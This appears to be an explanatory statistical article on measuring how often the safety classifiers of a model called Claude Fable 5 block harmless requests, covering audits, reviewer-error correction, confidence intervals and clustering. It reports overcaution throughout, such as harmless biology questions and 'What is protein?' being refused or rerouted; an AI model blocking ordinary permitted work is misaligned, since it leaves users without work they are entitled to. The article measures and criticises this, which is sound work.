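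The 0.05% figure could still be right. If blocks are independent and each session has 100 requests, blocking 0.05% of queries would affect 4.9% of sessions, just under the official limit. But that match depends on a session length chosen for the example. The figure could also be a mix-up, since Anthropic's earlier weapons classifier flagged exactly 0.05% of queries in its trial on live traffic. Until Anthropic confirms it, 0.05% is better treated as an unverified press figure than as a measured rate for Fable 5.

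A third number, 0.03% of traffic, was Anthropic's estimate for its hidden restriction on helping to build competing AI models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) contrasts this restriction with the visible model switches for biology and cybersecurity. The fallback rate did not include the 0.03%, because at launch the hidden restriction did not switch models.

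The estimate is also out of date. On June 11, Anthropic told developers that it was making the restriction visible and that this would cause more false positives for a while. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so the company has to make it broader. The revised system card describes the new version but includes no traffic estimate.

### How the rate depends on the workload

The average rate over all traffic can be far from the rate a particular group experiences. According to the original system card, as quoted by Willison, the 0.03% of traffic affected came mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all of it came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent an average amount of traffic, the restriction would have affected 30% of their requests. Organisations that build AI models probably send far more than average. If the affected organisations accounted for 3% of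 all traffic, the restriction would have affected 1% of their requests, still more than 30 times the overall rate.

Independent testers saw much higher block rates than ordinary users did. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article from the month of the launch, collected results from several groups.

| Test | Share refused or rerouted | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (economically useful work) | About 8% | Task |
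| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 9% | Question |
| Agents' Last Exam (long agent tasks) | About 35% | Task |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% | Question |

Part of the difference comes from the unit being counted. An agent task involves many steps, and the filter sometimes intervened partway through. If a task took 50 requests and blocks were independent, a block rate of 0.86% per request would disrupt 35% of tasks. The subject of the requests matters more than the unit. Most of the fallbacks in the Artificial Analysis index came from science questions, which make up a far larger share of an exam full of graduate-level biology than of everyday traffic.

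Vals AI's results show that an overall score can hide this. The company scored Fable 5 once with the fallback model's answers included and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The difference is the share of questions that the filter refused and the fallback model got right, so the filter must have refused at least 37.6% of them.

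None of these percentages is a false-block rate. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, so many of the refusals were intended, even when the exam question was harmless.

The overall rate is a weighted average. If a share $w_k$ of requests belongs to workload $k$, which has a block rate of $B_k$, then

$$B = \sum_k w_k B_k$$

Suppose that 99% of traffic is ordinary work with a block rate of 0.02%, and 1% is biology with a block rate of 3%. The overall rate is 0.0198% + 0.03%, or about 0.05%, and 60% of the blocks are in biology. If biology's share of traffic rises to 3%, the overall rate more than doubles, to 0.11%, even though the filter hasn't changed.

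By the same arithmetic, an 85% cut in biology blocks, the size of the cut in Anthropic's August update, would lower the overall rate by only about half in the example with 1% biology traffic. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* similarly objects to the 5% figure, arguing that what matters is whose work the safeguards affect. A company deciding whether to rely on a model would learn more from a few thousand of its own typical requests than from the provider's average.

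### Auditing a sample of blocks

A log shows how many requests the filter blocked, but not how many it should have let through. For that, someone has to read them. Suppose a provider handled 1,000,000 requests last week and its filter blocked 500. The audit goes as follows:

1. List every block once, leaving out automatic retries and turns that sticky routing sent to the fallback model.
2. Draw 200 blocks at random from the list.
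3. Give reviewers everything the filter read, along with the written policy that applied on the day, and have them label each block as correct or false.
4. Scale the result up to all 500 blocks.

If the reviewers judge 150 of the 200 to be false, the false share is 75%. That suggests about 375 false blocks in total, or 0.0375% of all requests.

A different sample of 200 would have given a slightly different share. The 95% interval, calculated with the standard Wilson formula, runs from 68.6% to 80.5%, which is 343 to 402 false blocks, or 0.034% to 0.040% of requests. If the provider only wants to know about these 500 blocks, the interval is narrower, roughly 70% to 80%, because the reviewers have already read 40% of them.

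The interval assumes that the 200 labels are independent. If they came from only 50 conversations, and all the blocks in a conversation deserved the same label, the audit would in effect contain 50 cases, and the interval would widen to about 62% to 85%. Sampling one block per conversation avoids this problem, but the result then describes blocked conversations rather than blocks.

Auditors often sample some policy categories more heavily than others to get enough cases from each, and then they have to weight the labels. Suppose the 500 blocks consist of 400 for cybersecurity and 100 for biology, and reviewers read 100 of each, finding 90 false blocks in cybersecurity and 40 in biology. Pooling the labels gives 130 out of 200, or 65%. The correct estimate scales each category's result to its total number of blocks, which gives 360 + 40 = 400 false blocks out of 500, or 80%.

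Some blocks will remain unclear even to a careful reader. Reviewers need a third label for them, because guessing would hide the uncertainty. If 20 of the 50 blocks not judged false were unclear, the false share would be between 75% and 85%, before allowing for sampling error.

The audit also yields three fractions that people tend to confuse. In the original example, 75% of blocks were false, and 0.0375% of requests met a false block. The strict false-positive rate is the number of false blocks divided by the number of harmless requests. If 990,000 of the million requests were harmless, it is 375 / 990,000, or 0.0379%. The last two fractions are almost equal because nearly all traffic is harmless. The same filter's false blocks can sound alarming or negligible depending on which fraction is reported.

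Anthropic appears to run some audit of this kind, because its billing depends on the outcome. It charges developers for refusals that arrive before any output in the biology, competing-AI and reasoning-extraction categories, where, as of September 2026, it measures "low volumes of false positives". It does not charge for such refusals in cybersecurity or general harms.

Anthropic publishes no numbers for any of these categories, and a category can have few false blocks but a high rate of them. A category with 90 false blocks out of 100 has fewer than one with 500 out of 10,000. Developers therefore cannot infer from the billing rule that false blocks are rare among biology requests.

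### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers' mistakes can bias an audit. When most blocks are false, reviewers have more chances to mistake a false block for a correct one than the reverse, so the audit tends to underestimate the share of blocks that are false.

A formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 corrects for this. They developed it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let $\pi$ be the true share of false blocks and $q$ the share that reviewers report. The sensitivity, $Se$, is the probability that a reviewer recognises a false block, and the specificity, $Sp$, is the probability that a reviewer recognises a correct one. Reviewers report a false block either because it is one and they recognise it, or because it is not and they get it wrong:

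$$q = \pi\,Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the correction:

$$\pi = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

If reviewers are right 90% of the time in both directions, the reported 75% corrects to (0.75 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.65 / 0.80, or 81%. The estimate rises from 375 false blocks to about 406, or 0.041% of requests. As a check, if 812.5 of 1,000 blocks are false, reviewers correctly label 90% of them as false, or 731.25, and wrongly label 10% of the other 187.5 as false, or 18.75. The total is 750, which matches the reported 75%.

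The correction also widens the interval. Applying the formula to both ends of the earlier interval gives 73% to 88%, a range of 15 percentage points instead of 12. Even this interval is too narrow, because the calculation assumes the auditors know the reviewers' accuracy exactly.

The corrected share is sensitive to that assumption. If reviewers recognise only 80% of false blocks, with the specificity still at 90%, the corrected share is 93%. If they recognise 75%, it is 100%, and if they recognise 70%, the formula gives 108%. Since no share can exceed 100%, a result of 108% means that the assumed accuracy is wrong or that the share in the sample is unusually high by chance.

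Measuring reviewers' accuracy requires cases with known answers. An auditor can have a panel of experts decide the correct labels for about 100 blocks, then mix these blocks into the reviewers' ordinary work. The cases have to be as difficult as real ones. Any reviewer would correctly label a cake recipe or a request for ransomware, so using such easy cases would overstate accuracy. Reviewers disagree about requests such as scanning a server that may or may not belong to the user.

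Agreement between two reviewers is a poor measure of whether they are right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of cases. Two reviewers who learned the same mistaken reading of the policy could agree on nearly every case and both be wrong.

A language model could label all 500 blocks cheaply, but its labels would need the same correction. If its developers gave it the same rules and examples as the filter, it may also repeat the filter's mistakes and label false blocks as correct. The scoring artefacts in Kadadekar's study of batching and refusals show how much automated labels can distort a small rate.

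### Who judges, and what they may see

A reviewer who knows that the filter blocked a request may look for a reason to justify the block. To withhold that knowledge in a blind review, the auditor mixes blocked requests with similar ones that passed, hides the filter's verdict, score and category along with any user complaint, and asks the reviewer only whether the policy allows each request.

The passed requests have to resemble the blocked ones. If reviewers see 200 blocked questions about network security mixed with 200 passed requests for holiday plans, they will soon guess which are which. Answers that break off partway also reveal the block. One remedy is to cut the answers to passed requests at a similar point, though reviewers must still see all the text the filter had processed when it triggered.

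The choice of reviewer also affects the label. Providers have a good argument for using their own staff, who know the unpublished details of the rules and may be able to see related traffic. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, so a request that seems innocent on its own may be one step in a harmful project. But users know what they were trying to do and often understand the field better than a general reviewer. A toxicologist, for example, can recognize a question from a standard textbook.

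Providers and users also have a stake in the result, since a provider looks better with fewer false blocks and a user who wants access has reason to call a request harmless. A sensible compromise is to have outside specialists label a random part of the sample without seeing the staff's labels, and to publish how often the specialists and staff disagreed. The comparison would also help estimate the accuracy figures that the Rogan–Gladen correction needs.

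Privacy rules limit what any reviewer can read. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic for Fable 5 and models of similar capability, including traffic from business customers. It logs all human access to the data and deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases. One of its stated reasons for keeping the data is to reduce false positives.

An audit under these rules has to draw and label its sample within a month. The labels can stay on file, but once the text is deleted, a second reviewer can't check a disputed case. The rule also creates a problem for customers with confidential material. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because the private questions would have been stored.

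If a provider keeps no data, reviewers cannot read the blocked conversations, but it may still be possible to count the blocks. Anthropic's sticky routing, for instance, identifies a conversation by a hash, a short code computed from its text, without storing the messages. A log of these hashes could show that 15 blocks came from one conversation, but not whether the conversation was harmless.

Blocked requests that the provider cannot read add uncertainty that a larger sample cannot remove. If 100 of the 500 blocks came from customers whose data the provider does not keep, and 75% of the readable 400 were false, the audit has found 300 false blocks. The true total could be from 300 to 400, or 60% to 80% of all blocks. The unreadable requests may not resemble the others, because customers who insist on deletion often work in sensitive fields such as medicine or security.

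### Whether safety-margin blocks count

The largest disagreement is over whether a block counts as false when the request was harmless but the provider chose to block it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" in the week of the launch, and the system switched to a weaker model. Soon afterwards, the same question got a normal answer. The switch was a mistake by any ordinary standard, but it was what Anthropic intended at the time.

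A provider can argue that such blocks should not count as errors, because the classifier worked as its designers intended and a more accurate one set to the same wide margin would also have blocked these requests. If a single false-block figure includes them, a cautious provider could score worse than one that misses more attacks.

A block on a harmless request should count as false even if the provider intended it, because the user's work stops either way. Excluding intended blocks would also let a provider lower its false-block rate without helping anyone. For example, it could declare all of biology off limits, and every blocked biology question would then count as a correct block.

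Anthropic's own language supports the user on this point. In June, it described blocks in the safety margin as "these kinds of false positives". In August, it used the term again for very low-risk requests within the margin. It did not apply the term to dual-use research, such as virology and molecular design, which it continued to block on purpose.

A workable rule is to judge each block against the written policy. A block is false if the policy allows the request, even if a deliberately wide margin caused the block, and correct if the policy restricts the request, even if the user had a good reason to ask. An audit can still report these groups separately so that readers who prefer another definition can calculate their own totals.

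Suppose the 200 reviewed blocks consist of 40 plain classifier errors, 110 allowed requests in the safety margin, 30 restricted dual-use requests with an apparently legitimate purpose, and 20 prohibited requests. The false-block rate then depends on the definition:

| What counts as false | Reviewed blocks | Estimate for all 500 | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier errors only | 40 | 100 | 0.010% |
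| Errors and allowed requests in the margin | 150 | 375 | 0.0375% |
| All of these and legitimate dual-use requests | 180 | 450 | 0.045% |

The definition changes the result by a factor of 4.5, far more than the sampling interval or the correction for reviewer error.

If a provider creates the margin by lowering the threshold, it can separate errors from margin blocks by comparing each blocked request's score with the normal threshold. With a normal threshold of 0.50 and a cautious one of 0.30, a harmless request that scores 0.35 is a margin block, and a cake recipe that scores 0.90 is an error. This test fails when the margin is built into the classifier's training, as it was when Anthropic taught its biology classifier a very broad set of rules. Reviewers then have to compare the request with the rules.

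Whether a block counts as false also depends on the policy, which can change. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to do some searches for software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 was meant to block, so blocking the same request could be correct on Fable 5 but false on Fable 5.1. If 20 of the 30 legitimate dual-use requests in the example were of this kind, applying the newer policy to the same 200 blocks would raise the number of false blocks from 150 to 170, and the rate from 0.0375% to 0.0425%.

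## Confidence intervals when blocks are rare

A tester who sends 1,000 harmless requests and counts 8 blocks has observed a false block rate of 0.8%. Another 1,000 requests from the same traffic might produce 5 blocks, or 12. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of plausible rates. It accounts only for sampling error, not for wrong labels or a sample drawn from the wrong traffic.

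### What 95% means, and where the normal formula fails

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the method, not any single result. If many testers each drew a fresh sample and calculated an interval the same way, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate. Statisticians call the actual share the method's coverage. If coverage is only 80%, the intervals are too narrow to be called 95% intervals.

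The textbook formula for $k$ blocks in $n$ requests, with $\hat p = k/n$, is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The Wald confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). If a test records no blocks, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the test hasn't proved that the filter never blocks anything.

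Suppose the true rate is 0.05% and the tester sends 1,000 requests. The chance of seeing no blocks is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 61%, and the interval then excludes the true rate. This "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate only 39% of the time.

Sending more requests improves coverage, but erratically. Coverage is 94% with 5,900 requests and drops to 80% with 6,000. When a sample of $n$ requests contains one block, the interval's upper limit is about 2.96/$n$, which is 0.0502% for 5,900 requests and 0.0493% for 6,000. The true rate lies between these two limits, so the interval from 6,000 requests misses it whenever the sample contains exactly one block. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call this "chaotic" and warn that the usual textbook rules about when the formula is safe are misleading.

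Researchers who test language models disagree about how large a test must be to use confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends these intervals for tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 small tests and found that, even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They accept the intervals for tests with thousands of questions. When blocks are rare, even thousands of requests can be too few, because the number of blocks matters more than the number of requests. If one request in 2,000 is blocked, a tester who sends 6,000 requests expects only three blocks.

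### Four better intervals

**Clopper–Pearson.** This method asks which rates would make the observed count surprising. The upper limit is the rate at which $k$ or fewer blocks would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which $k$ or more would. Both are quantiles of the beta distribution, which spreadsheets provide as `BETA.INV`:

$$L = \text{Beta}^{-1}(0.025;\,k,\,n-k+1) \qquad U = \text{Beta}^{-1}(0.975;\,k+1,\,n-k)$$

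With no blocks, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$, which is 7.9% for 45 requests. For 8 blocks in 1,000 requests, the interval runs from 0.35% to 1.6%. The coverage is at least 95% and often higher, so the interval tends to be wider than necessary. It suits a tester who wants to publish a claim such as "the rate is below 2%" and would rather be too cautious than wrong.

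**Wilson.** The Wilson interval also uses the bell curve, but it calculates the spread from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. It therefore doesn't collapse at zero:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Both Brown and colleagues and Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for small samples. It works well for proportions in the middle of the range, such as the share of audited blocks that are false, but is less reliable for very rare events. If the true block rate is 0.017% and the tester sends 1,000 requests, a single block gives a 95% interval that starts at 0.0177%, just above the true rate. The interval therefore contains the true rate only when there are no blocks, which happens 84% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains it 99% of the time.

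**Poisson.** When blocks are rare and requests numerous, the number of blocks follows the Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected count. The limits for that count are

$$\lambda_L = \tfrac12\chi^2_{0.025}(2k) \qquad \lambda_U = \tfrac12\chi^2_{0.975}(2k+2)$$

where $\chi^2_q(d)$ is the $q$ quantile of the chi-square distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom ($\lambda_L$ is 0 when $k$ is 0). Dividing by $n$ gives the rate. The method is convenient for large logs because one short table serves for any number of requests.

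| Blocks counted | 95% limits for the expected count |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 20 | 12.2 to 30.9 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |
| 500 | 457 to 546 |

An observed block rate of 0.05% has a confidence interval of 0.016% to 0.117% if it comes from 5 blocks in 10,000 requests, and 0.046% to 0.055% if it comes from 500 blocks in a million.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which rates seemed plausible before the test. If the prior is $\text{Beta}(a, b)$, the distribution after the test is $\text{Beta}(a+k,\ b+n-k)$, and the interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point. Bowyer and colleagues use $a = b = 1$, the uniform prior, under which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

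If the prior is right, the true rate has a 95% chance of lying inside the Bayesian interval, which is how many people mistakenly read a confidence interval. That probability is useful for decisions, but the prior can outweigh the data. Suppose the prior comes from an earlier measurement of 5 blocks in 10,000 requests ($a = 5$, $b = 9{,}995$). The interval before any new data is 0.016% to 0.102%, and after 45 requests without a block it is the same to three decimal places. With the uniform prior, the same 45 requests give an upper limit of 7.7%, about 75 times as high. A Bayesian interval is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its prior.

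| Method | 0 blocks in 45 | 8 blocks in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | 0.25% to 1.35% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 7.9% | 0.35% to 1.57% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.9% | 0.41% to 1.57% |
| Poisson | 0% to 8.2% | 0.35% to 1.58% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.06% to 7.7% | 0.41% to 1.57% |

The four better methods nearly agree on the upper limit, which is usually the limit that matters for a rare failure. The Poisson limit for 45 requests is slightly high because the approximation needs a larger sample.

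### No blocks at all: the rule of three

If a tester sends $n$ requests and sees no blocks, the true rate is probably below $3/n$. This rule of three comes from asking which rate would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n}$$

A tester needs about 3 / 0.0005 = 6,000 clean requests (exactly 5,990) to rule out a rate of 0.05%. This calculation uses a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about $3.7/n$, so a tester using that limit would need about 7,400 requests. For 45 clean requests, the rule of three gives 6.7% and the two-sided Clopper–Pearson limit is 7.9%, so a tester should state which kind of limit they are reporting.

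A good filter can easily fail such a test. If its true false-block rate is 0.01%, a fifth of the rate the tester wants to rule out, it has only a 55% chance of handling 6,000 requests without a false block. A tester could plan in advance to allow one false block, which takes about 9,500 requests for the same 95% limit. The filter would then pass 75% of the time.

The test plan has to be set before any data is collected, because some testers might be tempted to discard a run after a block and start again. At a true block rate of 0.05%, each new run of 6,000 requests has a 5% chance of having no blocks, so a tester who keeps restarting will more likely than not get a clean run within 14 attempts.

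### How many requests a precise estimate needs

Estimating a rate takes far more data than ruling one out. To estimate a rate $p$ to within a margin $d$ at 95% confidence, the tester needs roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

For a rate of 0.05% and a margin of 0.01 percentage points, a fifth of the rate, the normal formula gives a sample size of about 192,000 requests. The formula is acceptable here because the tester expects about 96 blocks. If exactly 96 occur, the Poisson interval is 0.041% to 0.061%, close to the planned 0.04% to 0.06%.

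The relative margin depends almost entirely on the number of blocks, $k$, and is about $1.96/\sqrt{k}$. Halving the margin requires four times as many blocks, and therefore four times as many requests. A margin of 10% would take about 768,000 requests. Few outside testers can send that many, but a large provider can collect them from its logs.

### Why randomness inside the filter does not widen the interval

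If the tester draws requests independently at random and sends each one once, the confidence interval for the overall block rate does not need to be wider for a nondeterministic filter than for a deterministic one.

Miller splits the variance of a test score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from randomness in the answers. Applied to blocks, the first part is the variation in block probability $p_i$ between requests, and the second is the randomness within each request. The variance of the estimated rate $\hat B$ is

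$$\text{Var}(\hat B) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\text{Var}(p_i) + \text{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]\Big) = \frac{B(1-B)}{n}$$

The two parts always add up to $B(1-B)$. The table applies this to the three cases described earlier, in which the rate is 0.05% but the blocks are concentrated, scattered or mixed.

| Case | Variance between requests (millionths) | Variance within requests (millionths) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
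| One request in 2,000 always blocked | 499.75 | 0 | 499.75 |
| In a million: 400 always blocked, 1,000 blocked 10% of the time | 409.75 | 90 | 499.75 |
| Every request blocked 0.05% of the time | 0 | 499.75 | 499.75 |

Each of the three filters has a 0.05% chance of blocking a randomly drawn request, so the distribution of the block count is the same whether the randomness comes from the tester's draw or the filter's decision. The 192,000 requests from the previous example are enough for all three filters, and the tester doesn't need to know which one is running.

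The result requires the noise to be independent from one request to the next. It would not be independent if, for example, a faulty software version ran for an hour and blocked many requests that would normally pass. A tester who happened to send the whole sample during that hour would calculate a misleadingly narrow interval around an unusually high rate.

Sending each request several times also breaks the conditions. If a tester sends 45 questions 100 times each and sees no blocks, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.07% for the 4,500 attempts. But if the filter has persistent blocks, the test contains only 45 independent observations, and up to 7.9% of similar questions could be blocked every time. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers as if they were separate questions and recommends averaging the attempts for each question first.

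Repeats reduce the part of the variance that comes from within requests, but new requests usually help more. In the mixed case in the table, 200,000 different requests give a margin of about 0.010 percentage points, while 100,000 requests sent twice give 0.013.

Setting the model's temperature to 0 is a poor way to get cleaner data. Miller shows that it can move variation from within questions to between them and change the average. For example, an output filter might block 2% of a model's sampled answers to a request but always pass the most likely answer. A test at temperature 0 would then record a block probability of zero instead of 2%.

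### Clustering by user, session or template

An interval does need to be wider when the sample contains groups of requests that tend to share an outcome. The design effect measures by how much the variance grows:

$$\text{deff} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of requests per group, and $\rho$, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar the outcomes within a group are. Grouping has no effect when $\rho$ is 0, while a group of $m$ requests provides only as much information as one request when $\rho$ is 1. The interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect, and dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

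Even a low correlation within groups can substantially increase the required sample size when the groups are large. With 100 requests per user and $\rho = 0.05$, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. This raises the number of requests needed to estimate a rate of 0.05% from 192,000 to 1.14 million.

#### A worked example

In the earlier log of 1,000 sessions with 20 requests each, ten sessions have 15 blocks each and the rest have none, so the block rate is 0.75%. A Wilson interval that treats all the requests as independent runs from 0.64% to 0.88%, which is far too narrow because the blocks are concentrated in so few sessions.

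Clustered standard errors correct for this by adding up the deviations within each session before squaring them. With $y_{ic} = 1$ if the filter blocked request $i$ in session $c$, and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (y_{ic}-\hat p)\Big)^2}$$

At the average rate, each session would have 0.15 blocks. The ten affected sessions each deviate by 15 − 0.15 = 14.85, and the other 990 by −0.15. The sum of squares is 10 × 14.85² + 990 × 0.15² = 2,227.5, and the standard error is √2,227.5 / 20,000, or 0.236 percentage points. The naive standard error is 0.061 points. The design effect is therefore about 15, and the 20,000 requests give about as much precision as 1,340 independent ones. The interval becomes 0.29% to 1.21%.

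The cluster bootstrap reaches a similar answer by simulation:

1. Draw 1,000 sessions at random from the log, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the block rate in this new set, keeping each session whole.
3. Repeat 10,000 times and take the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the results.

In this example, the interval is about 0.3% to 1.3%. It is less symmetric than the previous one, as expected with so few affected sessions. The bootstrap fails if the log contains no blocks, because every resample then has a rate of zero. In that case, the tester can apply the rule of three to sessions, which gives an upper limit of 0.3% for the share of sessions with a block.

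#### How large the effect is in practice

Miller compared clustered and naive standard errors on tests of Anthropic models. The clustered error was 3.05 times the naive one for a reading test with many questions about each passage, 1.88 times for mathematics problems translated into several languages, and 1.10 times for another reading test.

Templates can have an even larger effect. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on problems that differ only in details such as names and numbers. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Intervals that ignored the templates stayed the same width, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

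The same problem arises when a tester generates 6,000 harmless prompts by filling in ten templates. If the filter treats all variants of a template alike, a run with no blocks provides only ten independent observations, and the one-sided upper limit on the false-block rate is 26% instead of 0.05%.

Corrections calculated from the sample itself also need enough groups. In Qiu's experiment, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was 97% with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. On a set of programming tasks, its coverage was 53% with two code repositories and 0% with one, since a single group contains no information about how groups differ. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors gave poor coverage in small simulated tests.

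Qiu estimates $\rho$ from earlier data with more groups and widens the naive interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This brought the coverage for average scores back to between 93% and 98%. The experiment measured correct answers, which are common, so the method might work less well for blocks that affect one request in 2,000.

A provider can often avoid the problem by drawing single requests at random from its entire log. If the log contains billions of requests, a sample of 192,000 will rarely include many from the same session, and the ordinary interval is valid for the block rate in that log only. If one large customer caused half of the month's blocks and then left, next month's rate could fall well outside the interval.

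### An independent test of Claude Fable 5

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an undated web report, describes one of the few outside tests with a full set of counts. The testers took 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. They sent each question once, in a separate session of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and asked only for the letter of the answer. Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of the 120 (36%). Claude Opus 4.8, the control, answered all of them, so the questions and the test set-up were not enough on their own to cause a block.

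The intervals in the table use the Clopper–Pearson formula.

| Subject | Blocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 78% to 100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 45% to 92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 32% to 84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 27% to 79% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0% to 7.9% |

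The difference between biology and the unrelated subjects is far too large to be chance. It is also consistent with Anthropic's statement at the model's launch that it expected "a high number of false positives" in biology.

The overall figure of 36% means much less because it depends on which subjects the testers chose. If they had added eight more subjects like philosophy and seen no further blocks, the rate would have been 18%. A Wilson interval for 43 of 120 runs from 28% to 45%, but it treats the questions as a random sample from a single population. Clustering by subject triples the standard error, from 4.4 to 13.4 percentage points. Even the clustered error assumes that the testers picked subjects at random, but they deliberately picked some near the filter's targets and some far away.

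The sample contains the first 15 questions from each subject rather than a random draw, so the intervals in the table are valid for a subject only if those questions are typical of it.

The testers also conclude that the filter blocks high-school biology more than virology. The evidence is weak because only four questions across the two subjects got through, all in virology. If the filter treated the subjects alike, all four would come from the same subject about 10% of the time.

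The result of 0 blocks in 45 for unrelated subjects, which the testers call "clean", is compatible with a block rate of up to 7.9%, more than 150 times the 0.05% that some press coverage gave for Fable 5. If the true rate for such questions were 0.05%, a sample of 45 would contain no blocks 98% of the time. If it were 1%, the sample would still contain none 64% of the time. The test can therefore rule out frequent blocks in these subjects, but not rare ones.

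The test also does not measure production traffic, in which few people send bare exam questions through a coding tool. The testers asked each question only once, so the results do not show how many blocks were intermittent. In chemistry, the filter might always block nine of the questions and never the other six, or it might block each of the 15 with a probability of 60%. Sending the nine blocked questions again would produce nine blocks in the first case and, on average, 5.4 in the second. The single run is more informative for high-school biology, where the filter blocked all 15 questions. A filter that blocked each question half the time would do that only once in about 33,000 runs, so most of those blocks would probably recur.

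### The production figures for Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published two production figures for its weapons classifiers, one from 2025 and one from 2026. The two studies counted different things, so the figures are not a simple before-and-after comparison.

#### The 0.38% of 2025

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an early prototype of the system refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable in practice. They then trained new classifiers to block information about chemical weapons and tested them on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than for the same model without classifiers, a difference of 19 conversations.

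Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the work that the increase "was not statistically significant". The data, as Anthropic analysed them, did not rule out an increase of zero, but they also did not show that the classifiers had no effect on refusals.

Suppose the model alone refused 50 of the conversations (1%) and the guarded model refused 69. If these were two independent samples, the normal formula would give a 95% interval for the difference of −0.05 to 0.8 percentage points. The interval includes zero, so the increase is not significant. It also includes an increase of 0.8 points, twice the reported figure.

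Treating the two rates as independent wastes information if both come from the same conversations. In a separate set of 1,000 chemistry conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that the model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. A classifier that checks a finished exchange cannot undo a refusal, so the outcomes with and without it differ only when it blocks a conversation the model did not refuse.

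If the 0.38% came from a count of this kind, the classifiers added 19 blocks in 5,000 conversations and removed none. The Clopper–Pearson interval is then 0.23% to 0.59%, well above zero. If the researchers instead generated new answers for the guarded model, sampling could have added some refusals and removed others, and the calculation would need both counts. Miller, who also works at Anthropic, had recommended paired comparisons three months before the announcement because they give narrower intervals without requiring more data.

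The rate also depended strongly on the subject. The extra 3.4% for chemistry has a confidence interval of 2.4% to 4.7%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in the graduate-level GPQA test, compared with 1.5% of the easier chemistry questions in MMLU.

#### The 0.05% of 2026

The second figure comes from the shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. Cunningham and colleagues report that the system flagged 0.05% of queries, but they give neither the number of queries nor an interval in the main text. With 10,000 queries, the interval would be 0.016% to 0.117%, and with a million, 0.046% to 0.055%. A month of traffic on a major model probably contains far more than a million queries, in which case sampling error would be negligible if the queries were independent.

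The queries probably were not independent. The filter blocked nothing during this trial, so a single conversation could trigger it turn after turn. If the design effect were 15, as in the example with 1,000 sessions, the interval for a million queries would widen to 0.033% to 0.067%.

Anthropic describes the result as a refusal rate "on harmless queries" and as an 87% drop from the original system. The paper's 0.05% includes harmful queries, so the share of queries that were both harmless and flagged may have been lower.

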